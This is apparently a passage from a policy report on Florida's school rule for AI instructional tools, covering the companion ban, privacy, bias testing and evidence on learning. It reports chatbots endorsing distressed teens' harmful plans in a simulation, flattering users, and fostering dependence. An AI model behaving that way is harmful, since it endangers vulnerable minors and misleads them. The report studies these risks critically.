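The best-known incident is the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the companion platform Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. Florida is suing OpenAI in a separate case. According to CBS News, Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT helped users commit murders, mass shootings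 and suicides. ChatGPT is a general chatbot, which the school rule would allow a district to approve.

Lawmakers were concerned about more than these cases. Florida Senate staff, citing a Federal Trade Commission inquiry among other sources, wrote that systems that communicate like a friend or confidant may lead children to trust and form relationships with them.

How many teenagers this affects depends heavily on the definition. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in September and October 2025, found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media, a non-profit group that studies children's media use, reported that 72% of teenagers had used AI "companions". McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions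 in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, suggest that such figures may not measure the same thing. A definition that includes telling ChatGPT about your day will produce a much larger number than one limited to products like Replika. Pew's figures are more useful for the school rule because they separate casual conversation and emotional support from homework.

Research on harm is less developed than research on use. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and found that support and dependence were closely connected. A chatbot's constant availability made it easy to confide in, and some posters went on to describe attachment to it and harm to wellbeing, social life and schoolwork. People who post about relying on chatbots too much are not typical users, so the analysis can't show how common the problem is.

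The strongest evidence against counselling bots comes from a simulation. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, presented ten public therapy and companion bots with three fictional teenagers in distress, who asked them to endorse harmful or unwise plans. The bots endorsed roughly a third of the plans. The sample was small and chosen for convenience, and models have changed a good deal since, but that rate would be unacceptable in a school counsellor.

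The case on the other side is also serious. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of those, 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, although only 25% called it very helpful. The need is real, since about four in ten American teenagers with a recent major depressive episode receive no mental health services. McBain and colleagues caution that users may have found the advice helpful because it flattered them, and they did not assess its quality.

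They also found that 63% of the users had told nobody, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Such secrecy is a reason to keep these tools away from children, but paragraph (3)(f) covers only the tools a school provides, which adults could most easily supervise, and leaves private chatbots available. A supporter of the ban could reply that a school's approval would make a counselling bot seem safer than anyone has shown it to be. None of these studies tested a supervised tool run by a school. On the present evidence, the ban on simulated friendship looks well founded, but the ban on every tool that meets an emotional need is a precaution that goes further than the research.

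Districts should keep crisis safeguards switched on despite the ban. A homework chatbot that answers a mention of self-harm with a helpline number and the school counsellor's name is referring the pupil to people who can help. The rule has no express exception for such referrals, but it would be unreasonable to treat them as meeting emotional needs, and a district can say so in its policy.

### Eight common tools

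The table applies the September wording to eight products a district is likely to come across. "Uncertain" means the text supports more than one answer and the department would need to choose one.

| Tool | AI instructional tool? | Does the companion ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot on a school account | Yes, if pupils use it for schoolwork | Probably not with ordinary settings; yes if staff set it up as a friend |
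| Tutoring bot that writes its own explanations | Yes | Uncertain if it has a warm, human-like persona; otherwise no |
| Adaptive practice that selects from written questions | No | No, unless it has companion features |
| Plagiarism detector | No; uncertain if it also writes feedback to pupils | No |
| Translation app for an English learner | Probably yes | No |
| Teacher's lesson planner | No, if pupils have no access | No |
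| Search engine with AI answers | Uncertain | No |
| Pupil's own phone app | No, unless a teacher assigns it | No, unless the school deploys it |

The rule probably covers translation apps, which is the result most likely to surprise schools. Senate staff list translating languages among the applications of generative AI, and a translation app does produce new text from the text it receives. SB 482 also made an exception for translation when it restricted AI instructional tools before grade 6, which suggests that translation apps would otherwise have counted as such tools. The school rule has no such exception. A newly arrived pupil may therefore have to wait for a parent's opt-in before she can use the app in class, and the only non-AI alternative of comparable quality may be a bilingual adult. A district could argue that translation gives her access to the lesson and is not instruction,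 but the phrase "educational purposes" is broad. If the teacher uses the app to translate the worksheet for her, no opt-in is needed, because the pupil never uses the tool.

Using the lesson planner counts as "instructional use," which the rule defines to include any curriculum-related activity involving an AI system. But the term matters only when a district has approved an AI instructional tool and has to notify parents, so the definition does not make a staff lesson planner a pupil tool.

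The words "made available" leave it unclear whether search engines are covered. The AI summary at the top of a results page is generative, and pupils interact with it whenever they search. Leaving a search engine unblocked does not obviously amount to providing an AI tool for education, but setting it as the default on school laptops and assigning research tasks comes much closer. Where the product allows it, turning off the AI answers is simpler than arguing over whether the search engine is covered. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to treat the search engine as an AI instructional tool, which would mean asking for a parent's opt-in before a child uses it.

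The definition doesn't cover an app on a pupil's own phone, even if he uses it for homework in the school library. But when the phone is on the school's network, the Florida Department of Education's older internet safety requirements still apply. Schools must filter age-inappropriate material and block apps that don't protect pupils' personal information. A companion app might be blocked on either ground. If the pupil switches to his own mobile data, neither the filter nor the companion ban applies.

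## Reviewing a tool before a school approves it

The school rule implies that a district approves each AI instructional tool before pupils use it, but it does not set out a review procedure. The criteria are spread over most of its fifteen numbered requirements. Districts can build on the Florida Department of Education's *Student Online Personal Information Protection* (Rule 6A-1.09550), which already requires them to name someone to review the online services that pupils must use. St. Johns County School District's *Online Educational Services Agreements/Contracts* (2023) extends that review to free services and to those that only one class uses.

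The checks below begin with those staff can do on paper, because a bad contract can rule out a product before anyone spends days testing it. Clause numbers refer to paragraph (3)(e) of the Florida Department of Education's September text unless the table gives another paragraph.

| Step | Clause | Ask the vendor for | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companion features | (3)(f) | Feature list, advertising, default settings | The tool acts as a friend or meets emotional needs |
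| 2. Privacy | 7, 14, 15 | Contract, privacy policy, subcontractors, all data stored or inferred about a pupil | The vendor sells data, trains models on it or keeps hidden profiles |
| 3. Records | 12 | Retention settings, a sample export | Staff cannot retrieve a conversation from 30 days ago |
| 4. Disability access | 6 | Accessibility report | A pupil using a screen reader cannot finish a lesson |
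| 5. Accuracy, transparency, standards | 5, 6, 10 | Name of the underlying model, known limitations, map to state standards | Teachers find repeated errors in the course material |
| 6. Discrimination and forbidden concepts | 4 | The tool's instructions on race and sex | It endorses a forbidden concept or treats groups differently |
| 7. Viewpoint neutrality | 6 | Test results for the school version | Answers consistently favour one side |
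| 8. Age, VPK to grade 5 | 2 | Content filters, reading levels, trials with children | Answers do not suit the youngest intended grade |

Clause 10 adds a review of whether the tool improves learning, although a lack of studies cannot by itself block approval.

### Privacy and the contract

Section 1006.1494, the student privacy statute, covers the "operators" of websites and apps made for schools. It bars them from targeting advertising at pupils and from collecting more data than the service needs, according to the Florida Senate's *Student online personal information protection* (2024). It also limits profiling and the sale of student data, but allows profiles that serve school purposes. Only the state's Department of Legal Affairs, headed by the attorney general, can enforce the statute.

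The statute exempts general-audience services. A company that markets a school edition of its chatbot is almost certainly an operator, but a company may not be an operator if a teacher simply uses its ordinary accounts. Clause 15 of the school rule has no such exemption, because it limits which tools a district may approve, regardless of who makes them. The contract for a general chatbot therefore has to include the obligations that the statute would otherwise impose.

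Under clause 15, approved tools may not "sell, monetize, profile, or commercially exploit student data to train commercial AI models". The phrase "to train commercial AI models" could apply to all four verbs or only to "commercially exploit". If it applies to all four, the clause would allow tools to sell student data to advertisers, which the department is very unlikely to have intended.

It is harder to tell whether a vendor may train on conversations after removing the names. The statute lets operators improve educational products with data that they have not linked to an identified student, while clause 15 refers only to "student data", which it doesn't define. Removing a name also does little to hide the identity of a child who has typed in her street and her brother's school. A district can avoid the problem with a contract that bars both the vendor and the company supplying the underlying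 model from any training on pupils' conversations.

Clause 14 requires every AI instructional tool to comply with the online-services rule, including its review and approval step. This applies even though AI tools are opt-in and most of the rule concerns services that pupils are required to use. The reviewer must therefore check the terms of service against FERPA and against COPPA, the federal law on collecting data online from children under 13. The codified rule, which Justia publishes, allows commercial sharing of pupils' data if parents can refuse it, but clause 15 appears to remove this permission for AI tools.

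Clause 7 protects pupils from "undisclosed behavior monitoring, social scoring, or psychological profiling". If "undisclosed" applies to all three, a company could psychologically profile a child as long as it disclosed this. The more cautious reading applies the word only to monitoring, so a school would refuse all social scoring and profiling but could accept monitoring that the vendor discloses, such as an alert to staff when a pupil mentions self-harm. Estimating which fractions a pupil has mastered is ordinary adaptive teaching, which the statute expressly allows, but estimating her mood or persistence comes much closer to psychological profiling.

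The rule's preference for US data storage also covers processing, so a vendor that stores data in Ohio but runs its model in Ireland meets only the storage part. The district can still choose that vendor but should record its reasons.

The education-records rule, Rule 6A-1.0955, also applies. The Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of Amendment to Rule 6A-1.0955, Education Records* (2026) describes an amendment that went to the Board in July 2026. It covers sending threat management records, which schools keep on pupils they have assessed as possible dangers, to the colleges where those pupils enrol. The amendment is not about AI and adds nothing to the review of a tool. But if a chat led staff to open a threat assessment, a copy of the chat could be kept in that file and sent to the pupil's college.

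### When a chat log is an education record

Clause 12, the 30-day record-keeping requirement, is based on the assumption that a chat log is an education record under FERPA. FERPA defines an education record as one that relates directly to a student and is maintained by the school or someone acting for it. A log under a student's own login meets the first condition, but a log from a shared classroom account that identifies nobody probably does not.

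The second condition is less certain. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that papers were not education records while classmates were marking them. It suggested that maintaining a record means keeping it in something like a filing cabinet or a permanent secure database. A chat that disappears when the pupil closes the window would therefore probably fall outside FERPA. Clause 12 requires the chat to be stored, which makes it much more likely to count as an education record. The vendor holds the log on the school's behalf, so the district cannot refuse a parent access because it is on a company's server.

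Thirty days is shorter than the period FERPA gives a school to answer a request, which is up to 45 days. FERPA also forbids a school to destroy a record while a request for it is pending. The vendor therefore needs a way to prevent a log from being deleted, and the reviewer should ask for a demonstration. A smaller conflict arises at the end of a course, when the privacy statute requires deletion on notice from the district. A district can satisfy both provisions by sending that notice 30 days after the last lesson.

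Parents have a good case for access to chat logs. Without the logs, a mother who has opted her son in cannot find out what the AI tutor told him, and a family that complains about a false or slanted answer has no evidence. But children type things into chatbots that they would never write in an exercise book or, often, tell an adult. If a 15-year-old mentions her violent father to an AI maths tutor, he may be entitled to read the conversation, and FERPA has no general exception for things a pupil would rather keep private. Stored conversations can also leak.

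The 30-day minimum seems reasonable, but the rule sets no maximum, and keeping logs for years would add a lot of risk for little benefit to parents. Deleting them automatically after 60 days would leave time for most requests. Pupils should also know before they start that parents and staff can read what they write.

### Access, accuracy and standards

Clause 6 requires tools to be accessible to pupils and educators with disabilities under state and federal law. The main federal laws are the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. A 2024 Justice Department rule under the ADA adopted a technical standard, WCAG 2.1 level AA, for public bodies' websites and apps, with compliance dates that depend on population. Vendors usually supply a report that measures their product against WCAG. These reports cover the menus and buttons but may not cover what the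 model generates. An AI tutor with an accessible chat window can still answer a blind pupil with a diagram that has no text description, so someone who uses a screen reader should work through a whole lesson.

The same clause requires tools to be "accurate" but sets no threshold. Taken literally, it would exclude every generative model, since all of them make mistakes. A district has to decide beforehand how many errors, and what kinds, it will accept. Teachers should write the test questions from course material and include wrong answers for the tool to mark, because an AI tutor that praises faulty work does more harm than one that gets an obscure date wrong.

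"Transparent" is also undefined. At a minimum, the vendor should name the underlying model, tell the district when it changes, and make clear to pupils that they are using software. A vendor can easily produce a chart matching its product to Florida's academic standards, but the chart proves little until a teacher has asked the tool to teach some of the benchmarks. Clause 5 does not exempt tools that have already passed the state's process for adopting instructional materials.

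### What section 1000.05 forbids

Clause 4 requires each tool, and its use, to comply with section 1000.05, the *Florida Educational Equity Act*. The Act prohibits discrimination in public education by race, colour, national origin, sex, disability, religion or marital status, and requires schools to treat antisemitic discrimination in the same way as racial discrimination. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for a court order and may recover legal fees. Reviewers can check a tool for discrimination by submitting the same essay under several pupils' names and comparing the feedback.

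In 2022 the Legislature widened the definition of discrimination through the Individual Freedom Act, which its opponents and many news reports call the "Stop WOKE Act". Instruction now counts as discrimination if it "espouses, promotes, advances, inculcates, or compels" belief in any of eight concepts:

1. One race, colour, national origin or sex is morally superior to another.
2. A person's race, colour, national origin or sex makes that person inherently racist, sexist or oppressive.
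3. Those characteristics determine a person's moral character or status as privileged or oppressed.
4. People cannot and should not try to treat others without regard to those characteristics.
5. A person bears responsibility, or deserves adverse treatment, for what members of the same group did in the past.
6. A person should receive adverse treatment to achieve diversity, equity or inclusion.
7. A person must feel guilt or anguish over such past actions.
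8. Virtues such as merit, hard work and objectivity are racist or sexist, or one group created them to oppress another.

A class may still discuss these ideas if the instruction is objective and does not endorse them. An AI history tutor may therefore explain what supporters of reparations for slavery believe, but it may not tell a pupil that those supporters are right to hold her responsible.

The courts have blocked the additions only in higher education. In *Pernell v. Lamb* (7 July 2026), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, upheld a preliminary injunction on the ground that the law suppresses professors' viewpoints. The majority expressly limited its opinion to postsecondary education. Steptoe's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Injunction Against the Higher Education Provisions* notes that the full court or the Supreme Court could still review the decision.

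The eight concepts remain binding in K-12 schools, however, so a district reviewing a tutor has to test for them. In *Falls et al v. DeSantis et al* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida dismissed a challenge by two schoolteachers and a kindergartner without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The judge reasoned that an order against the State Board would not help the teachers, because their districts would still have to obey the statute.

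### Measuring viewpoint neutrality

The rule does not define "viewpoint neutral" either. In American law the phrase usually describes how a government treats other people's speech, so it fits a tutor awkwardly. It can't mean giving every opinion equal weight, because clause 6 also requires accuracy and compliance with state standards, and Florida takes some positions itself, such as by requiring lessons on the victims of communism. A workable meaning is treating different views evenly on questions that the standards leave open and on which informed people disagree, such as the minimum wage or immigration levels.

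Researchers have no agreed measure of chatbot bias. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged this when it published its own test, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

**Questionnaires and votes.** The Political Compass questionnaire places respondents on an economic left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which examines how stable models' scores on it are, reports that models told to answer as centrists gave much the same answers as they did with no instruction. A vendor's assurance that it told its model to be centrist may therefore mean little. The study also set out to test whether small models score near the centre merely because they respond weakly to the content of the questions. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary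 Voting Records*, had models predict votes on parliamentary motions and compared the predictions with the recorded votes. This method ties the result to real parties, but pupils rarely ask an AI tutor how it would vote.

**Paired requests** are the method closest to classroom use. A reviewer asks for the same help from opposite sides, such as an argument for raising the minimum wage and then one against. Anthropic uses this method to check whether a model treats the two requests differently. In November 2025 the company scored its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 at about 95% for even-handedness, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*. Newer models have since superseded these, so the method is more useful to a district than the ranking.

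The scores also depend on the grader, which was itself an AI model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts, the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request. A school should count such an answer as a failure, because a pupil who asks for one side's case and gets a polite evasion has not been treated equally.

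OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reported that its models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than the company's earlier models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) had an AI judge place each answer on a five-point scale between a left-wing and a right-wing sample text. Teachers could easily use this method, though the midpoint of the scale depends on which two samples they choose.

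One way to check a tool for political bias is to ask people to rate its answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of. Its 7,434 participants gave 208,152 ratings of answers to 200 prompts from Reddit users. Liberals gave every model except Grok higher approval than conservatives did, and approval fell when the prompts were charged. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant and prompting made some models more neutral. Approval is a useful check on the company's own judgement, but it can't replace accuracy, because both sides may like an answer that is vague or wrong.

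These results mostly concern general models, but schools buy products built on them. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* says the company reinforces neutrality on Claude.ai with instructions included in every conversation. A tutoring company that licenses the same model writes its own instructions, so the model's published score doesn't apply to its product. The district should test the version that pupils will use, from a pupil account.

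A feasible test would use about 40 pairs of requests from the civics and history courses, some worded in the angry or leading way a pupil might use. A small, politically mixed panel that does not know the test's purpose would judge whether the tool answered both requests in each pair equally readily, fully and accurately. This test can catch a strong slant but will miss a slight one, and it covers long conversations only if staff hold some with the tool.

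Even-handedness can also conflict with section 1000.05. Suppose a pupil asks for a persuasive essay arguing that hard work is a racist idea, and then for one arguing the opposite. A tutor that treats both requests equally would write both essays, but the first would promote the eighth concept, while state law allows criticism of it. The simplest solution is to have the tutor explain what each side argues about the eight concepts, without writing advocacy for either.

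### Tools for the youngest pupils

In the additional review for VPK to grade 5, the reviewer must confirm that the content suits the children's age and development, complies with Florida law and matches state standards. Every tool has to meet the last two conditions, so this review adds only the judgement about age and development. The rule does not specify who makes that judgement. An early-years teacher is an obvious choice, and a separate signed record would show that the review took place.

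One reading isn't enough to review a chatbot, because it can produce something new for each child. Staff should test it by writing as children do, with misspellings, abrupt changes of subject and questions about death or where babies come from. They should also check whether the child can read the answers without help. Florida bars classroom instruction on sexual orientation and gender identity through grade 8, though a 2024 legal settlement clarified that merely mentioning them is allowed. A tutor that answers "ask your teacher or a parent" would stay well within that limit. The company that supplies the underlying model may also set a minimum age in its terms, which a tutoring firm can't waive.

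### A worked review

Suppose a company offers a district a social studies tutor for grades 4 to 8 called "Gulfside". Pupils chat with it about their lessons, and it runs on a large AI company's general model. It has no persona and makes no claims about friendship, so it passes the first step.

The contract is a problem because it lets the company use de-identified conversations "to improve our services". The system also keeps a frustration score for each pupil. The company agrees to delete the contract term and turn off the scoring. It stores and processes data in Virginia, which meets the preference for keeping data in the US. Its logs expire after 14 days, which clearly fails clause 12, but the company can extend this to 60 days and shows that it can freeze an individual log.

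The accessibility report lists no problems, but a blind staff member finds that Gulfside draws timelines as images with no description. The company replaces them with text. Gulfside correctly answers 97 of the teachers' 100 questions. The district had set a pass mark of 95 and allowed no errors on core civics, but one of the three wrong answers is that a simple majority of voters can amend Florida's constitution. An amendment needs 60%. The company corrects the course material, and Gulfside passes a second set of questions.

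When asked for a persuasive essay on inherited guilt, Gulfside writes one that tells pupils to feel ashamed of their race. That breaches section 1000.05, so the company adds an instruction to explain such arguments without advocating them. In the neutrality test, the panel finds unequal answers in 12 of 40 pairs, and 10 of the 12 favour the same side. If neither side had an advantage, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The company revises the instructions again, and the panel tests Gulfside on 40 new pairs that the company has not seen. It finds unequal answers in nine pairs, with five favouring one side and four the other.

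Gulfside does worse in the age review. It answers a supposed nine-year-old's question about slavery with a graphic account of a whipping, in prose that suits a 14-year-old, and it has no separate setting for younger children. The district refuses Gulfside for grades 4 and 5 but approves it for grades 6 to 8. As a condition of approval, the company must give notice before changing the underlying model, so that staff can repeat the accuracy, section 1000.05 and neutrality tests. The company has no independent study of whether Gulfside helps pupils learn. This does not prevent approval, but the district will have to evaluate the effect on learning itself.

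## Judging whether an AI tool helps students learn

Under Clause 10 of the Florida Department of Education's September text, districts and charter boards must make the vendor disclose an AI instructional tool's known instructional limitations and any independent studies of its effectiveness before they approve the tool. The absence of studies "may not, by itself, preclude approval". Once pupils are using the tool, districts and boards must review whether it improves results and decide whether to keep it.

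A district therefore can't have a blanket policy of refusing tools that have no studies behind them. It can still refuse such a tool if it also did badly on the teachers' accuracy questions, and it can refuse a tool because its studies found no benefit. The restriction seems to apply only to approval, so a district that still has no evidence of a benefit after two years of use could probably drop the tool for that reason.

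The clause sets no date for the first review, no interval between reviews and no minimum gain. It also doesn't define "independent", although companies are often involved in studies of their own products. Medly, which makes an AI tutor for the science exams that English pupils take at 16, paid an outside firm for *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) and supplied the usage data. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi tested Google's model on Eedi's site. A district could reasonably count the Medly evaluation as independent, while noting that Medly paid for it, and treat the Google trial as the vendor's research.

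### What the ESSA tiers can show

The clause gives "ESSA studies" as an example of evidence. ESSA, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, is the main federal school law, and it sorts research on educational programmes into four tiers. The table summarises the statutory definitions, as set out by the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction.

| Tier | Study required | What it can show | What it can't show |
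|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong | Randomised experiment | The programme caused a gain in the schools studied | That it works in other grades or in a newer version |
| 2. Moderate | Quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups without random assignment | The programme probably caused a gain | That no hidden difference, such as keener teachers, explains it |
| 3. Promising | Correlational study with statistical controls | Users did better than apparently similar non-users | Whether the programme or the kind of pupil who uses it made the difference |
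| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | A research-based explanation of why it should work, with a study planned or under way | There is a reason to try it | Anything about results |

According to the Kentucky Department of Education, the top three tiers require a statistically significant positive effect, and the top two also require at least 350 participants in more than one district or school. An experiment that loses many participants drops to tier 2, according to the American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Criteria* (2019).

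A tier indicates how far to trust that an effect exists, but gives little information about its size. In a large enough trial, a gain too small for any teacher to notice can be statistically significant. One qualifying study is enough for a tier, but the U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investment* advises districts to consider all the relevant evidence, which would include trials that found no effect.

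Clause 10 of Florida's rule doesn't require any particular tier, but the source of the money might. According to the California Department of Education, federal school-improvement grants under section 1003 of Title I can pay only for programmes in tiers 1 to 3, while other funding under Titles I to IV can also pay for programmes in tier 4. A district that wants to buy an AI tutor with a school-improvement grant therefore needs one that meets tier 1, 2 or 3.

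### Scores with the tool and scores without it

Few studies of AI in education give strong evidence of cause and effect. By the November update of a Stanford University review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) had collected 1,686 papers and judged that 52 met that standard. The 868 papers added most recently included 201 randomised trials or quasi-experiments, of which 32 met it. Most of the new studies took place in colleges and universities. The review's March edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), included no strong study of American school pupils using AI, but there are now five.

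Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand something than when they have it do the work, although neither use helps consistently. A district also has to check whether students in a study could use the tool during the test, because the tool can improve results in one case and worsen them in the other.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two AI chatbots with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. During four 90-minute maths sessions, one group practised with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and another used a version that drew on teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only traditional resources such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the hint-giving version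 by 127%. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI, and the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The hint-giving version largely avoided this harm, but its users' exam scores were statistically the same as the textbook group's, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. A vendor of the hint-giving version could therefore report only the practice results and truthfully claim that its tool more than doubled pupils' grades.

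A US study in the Stanford review provides similar but less direct evidence. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a maths platform, before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to paste. After the release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 25% on text problems relative to graph problems. The researchers could not see who had used a chatbot, so the link to AI is an inference, but it is hard to think of another reason why results would worsen on only one kind of problem.

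The best-known favourable result comes from a Harvard study, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), in which 194 physics undergraduates took one lesson in class and another through an AI tutor, in random order. Students learned roughly twice as much from the AI lesson, as measured by a test straight afterwards. According to KQED, Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class and told it to make students try each problem before seeing the answer. The study covered only two lessons with able adults, so it is weak evidence about a term with 12-year-olds, and a same-day test doesn't measure what students retained.

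*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reported that pupils in Nigeria gained 0.31 standard deviations on a test after six weeks of after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.31 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But the test also covered knowledge of AI and digital skills, which the sessions naturally improved. Teachers also led the 800 pupils through the sessions (Vota, 2025), so part of the gain may come from extra hours with a teacher.

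Pupils' opinions are also a poor guide to how much a tool helps them learn. In an English study of 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, those who took notes understood and remembered more of a text than those who only used a chatbot. Yet the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

### What happened in ordinary classrooms

The most useful trials for a Florida district took place in Hamilton County, Tennessee, which includes Chattanooga. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report on two years of trials of Khanmigo, an AI tutor attached to Khan Academy's maths exercises that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each of 18 middle schools to use it in daily remedial sessions. The other grades kept their usual lessons, which in most schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

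Maths scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. Other research has found similar gains from Khan Academy exercises without AI. The way pupils used Khanmigo, as recorded in the message logs, may explain the similarity. Almost every pupil tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Pupils who chatted more did no better once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for how many skills they had mastered.

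Khan Academy could present this as a large randomised trial with a positive result, perhaps good enough for tier 1, even though the AI may have contributed nothing to that result. Florida's school rule counts Khanmigo as an AI instructional tool but does not count ordinary practice exercises. A district reviewing Khanmigo under clause 10 should therefore ask what the AI adds to the exercises, which this trial could not isolate.

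In a second Tennessee experiment, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 practised on the same maths software for one class period, with an AI tutor switched on for a random half. The AI slowed pupils down but helped them recover from mistakes in fewer attempts. It made no clear difference overall on a short test a week later. The most encouraging result was among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among them, those with the AI did about three percentage points better on one of the practised questions, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints that it has some positive value".

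A vendor's dashboard showing that pupils have "mastered" a skill is weak evidence of learning. Among pupils without AI, requiring three correct answers in a row raised the share who achieved this by almost 29 percentage points, but it did not improve their scores a week later.

Larger gains have come from trials in which adults had more control over how pupils used the AI. Google and its partner Fab AI ran an eight-week trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, in which teachers set the objectives and pupils worked with Gemini in pairs. Maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, and pupils who were already stronger gained more. In the Eedi trial, which involved 165 pupils in five British schools, human tutors checked every message before a pupil saw it and approved 76.4% with little or no editing. These pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors alone. Neither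 trial shows how well a class would learn using the same model unsupervised, and differences between countries may explain part of the contrast with Tennessee.

The evidence for Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing tool for sixth-graders, is the type that vendors are most likely to submit. Two quasi-experiments compared its users with students in ordinary English lessons. Users scored about eight points higher on Tennessee's state test in one study and 10.5 points higher on Texas's in the other. But the Texas study found no significant difference on MAP, a separate reading test. A reviewer should ask for every outcome the researchers measured, not only those the vendor advertises.

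### How far the findings apply in Florida

The Tennessee results probably apply best to Florida because they come from American public schools, but they cover only grades 6 to 8 and maths, and the pupils who used Khanmigo were behind in the subject. Most of the trials in grades 9 to 12 took place abroad, and the one American experiment in the Stanford review had only 58 pupils. None of the school trials described here tested history or civics.

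Products also change. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4, which is long out of date, and newer models explain mathematics much better. But a better model may not solve the problems these trials exposed, which had as much to do with pupils as with the AI. Pupils in Turkey copied answers, and pupils in Tennessee ignored the tutor. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside each exercise, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it.

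The evidence is thinnest for the youngest pupils. No study of student tools in the Stanford review appears to have tested one specifically with children below grade 5. Chris Agnew, one of the reviewers, said in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* that there was very little research on AI in early childhood or pre-kindergarten. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* cites one promising study of a ChatGPT-based tool for word problems in primary schools, and suggests that young children may be less able to question a chatbot's answers. Oreopoulos and Low describe an elementary-school trial of an adaptive literacy platform that children used for only minutes a week. Assigning human tutors to encourage the children increased their use of the platform but not their achievement.

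A district that approves an AI reading tutor for six-year-olds is therefore experimenting, whatever the vendor's tier. The additional review for VPK to grade 5 doesn't cover whether children learn more. The rule doesn't prohibit a district from requiring a small trial before approving a tool for those grades.

Clause 10 also misses possible harm from tools that only teachers use. These tools fall outside Florida's definition, so a district has no duty to review their effect on learning. In another Turkish experiment, 193 teachers either received a chatbot for planning lessons and similar work or carried on as usual. Their pupils did not use the chatbot or know about it, but those whose teachers had it became less motivated and less confident. Average exam scores did not change, though they fell among pupils of the weaker teachers.

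### Comparing two groups of classes for a term

Suppose the district that approved Gulfside, the imaginary social studies tutor for grades 6 to 8, wants to know whether it works. One group of classes uses Gulfside for a term while another group does not, and then all the students take the same test without AI. The district wants to detect a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. That would be an ambitious gain for one term, since Khanmigo produced a smaller one over a full year.

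If pupils were independent of one another, the district would need about 1,570 in each group, or 63 classes of 25. But pupils in the same class share a teacher, a timetable and often an ability level, so 25 classmates provide much less information than 25 pupils from different classes. The number of classes needed in each group is

**15.7 × V ÷ d²**

where d is the gain to detect and V is the variance of a class's average score, with scores measured in standard deviations. The 15.7 comes from the usual convention of an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm. V equals the variance between classes plus the variance within classes divided by the number of pupils in a class.

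If a fifth of the variance in scores lies between classes, V is 0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 25, or 0.232, and the district needs 365 classes in each group. Adjusting for earlier test scores greatly reduces the number of classes needed, because those scores predict most of the differences unrelated to Gulfside. If they explain 80% of the variance between classes and half of the variance within classes, V falls to 0.04 + 0.40 ÷ 25, or 0.056.

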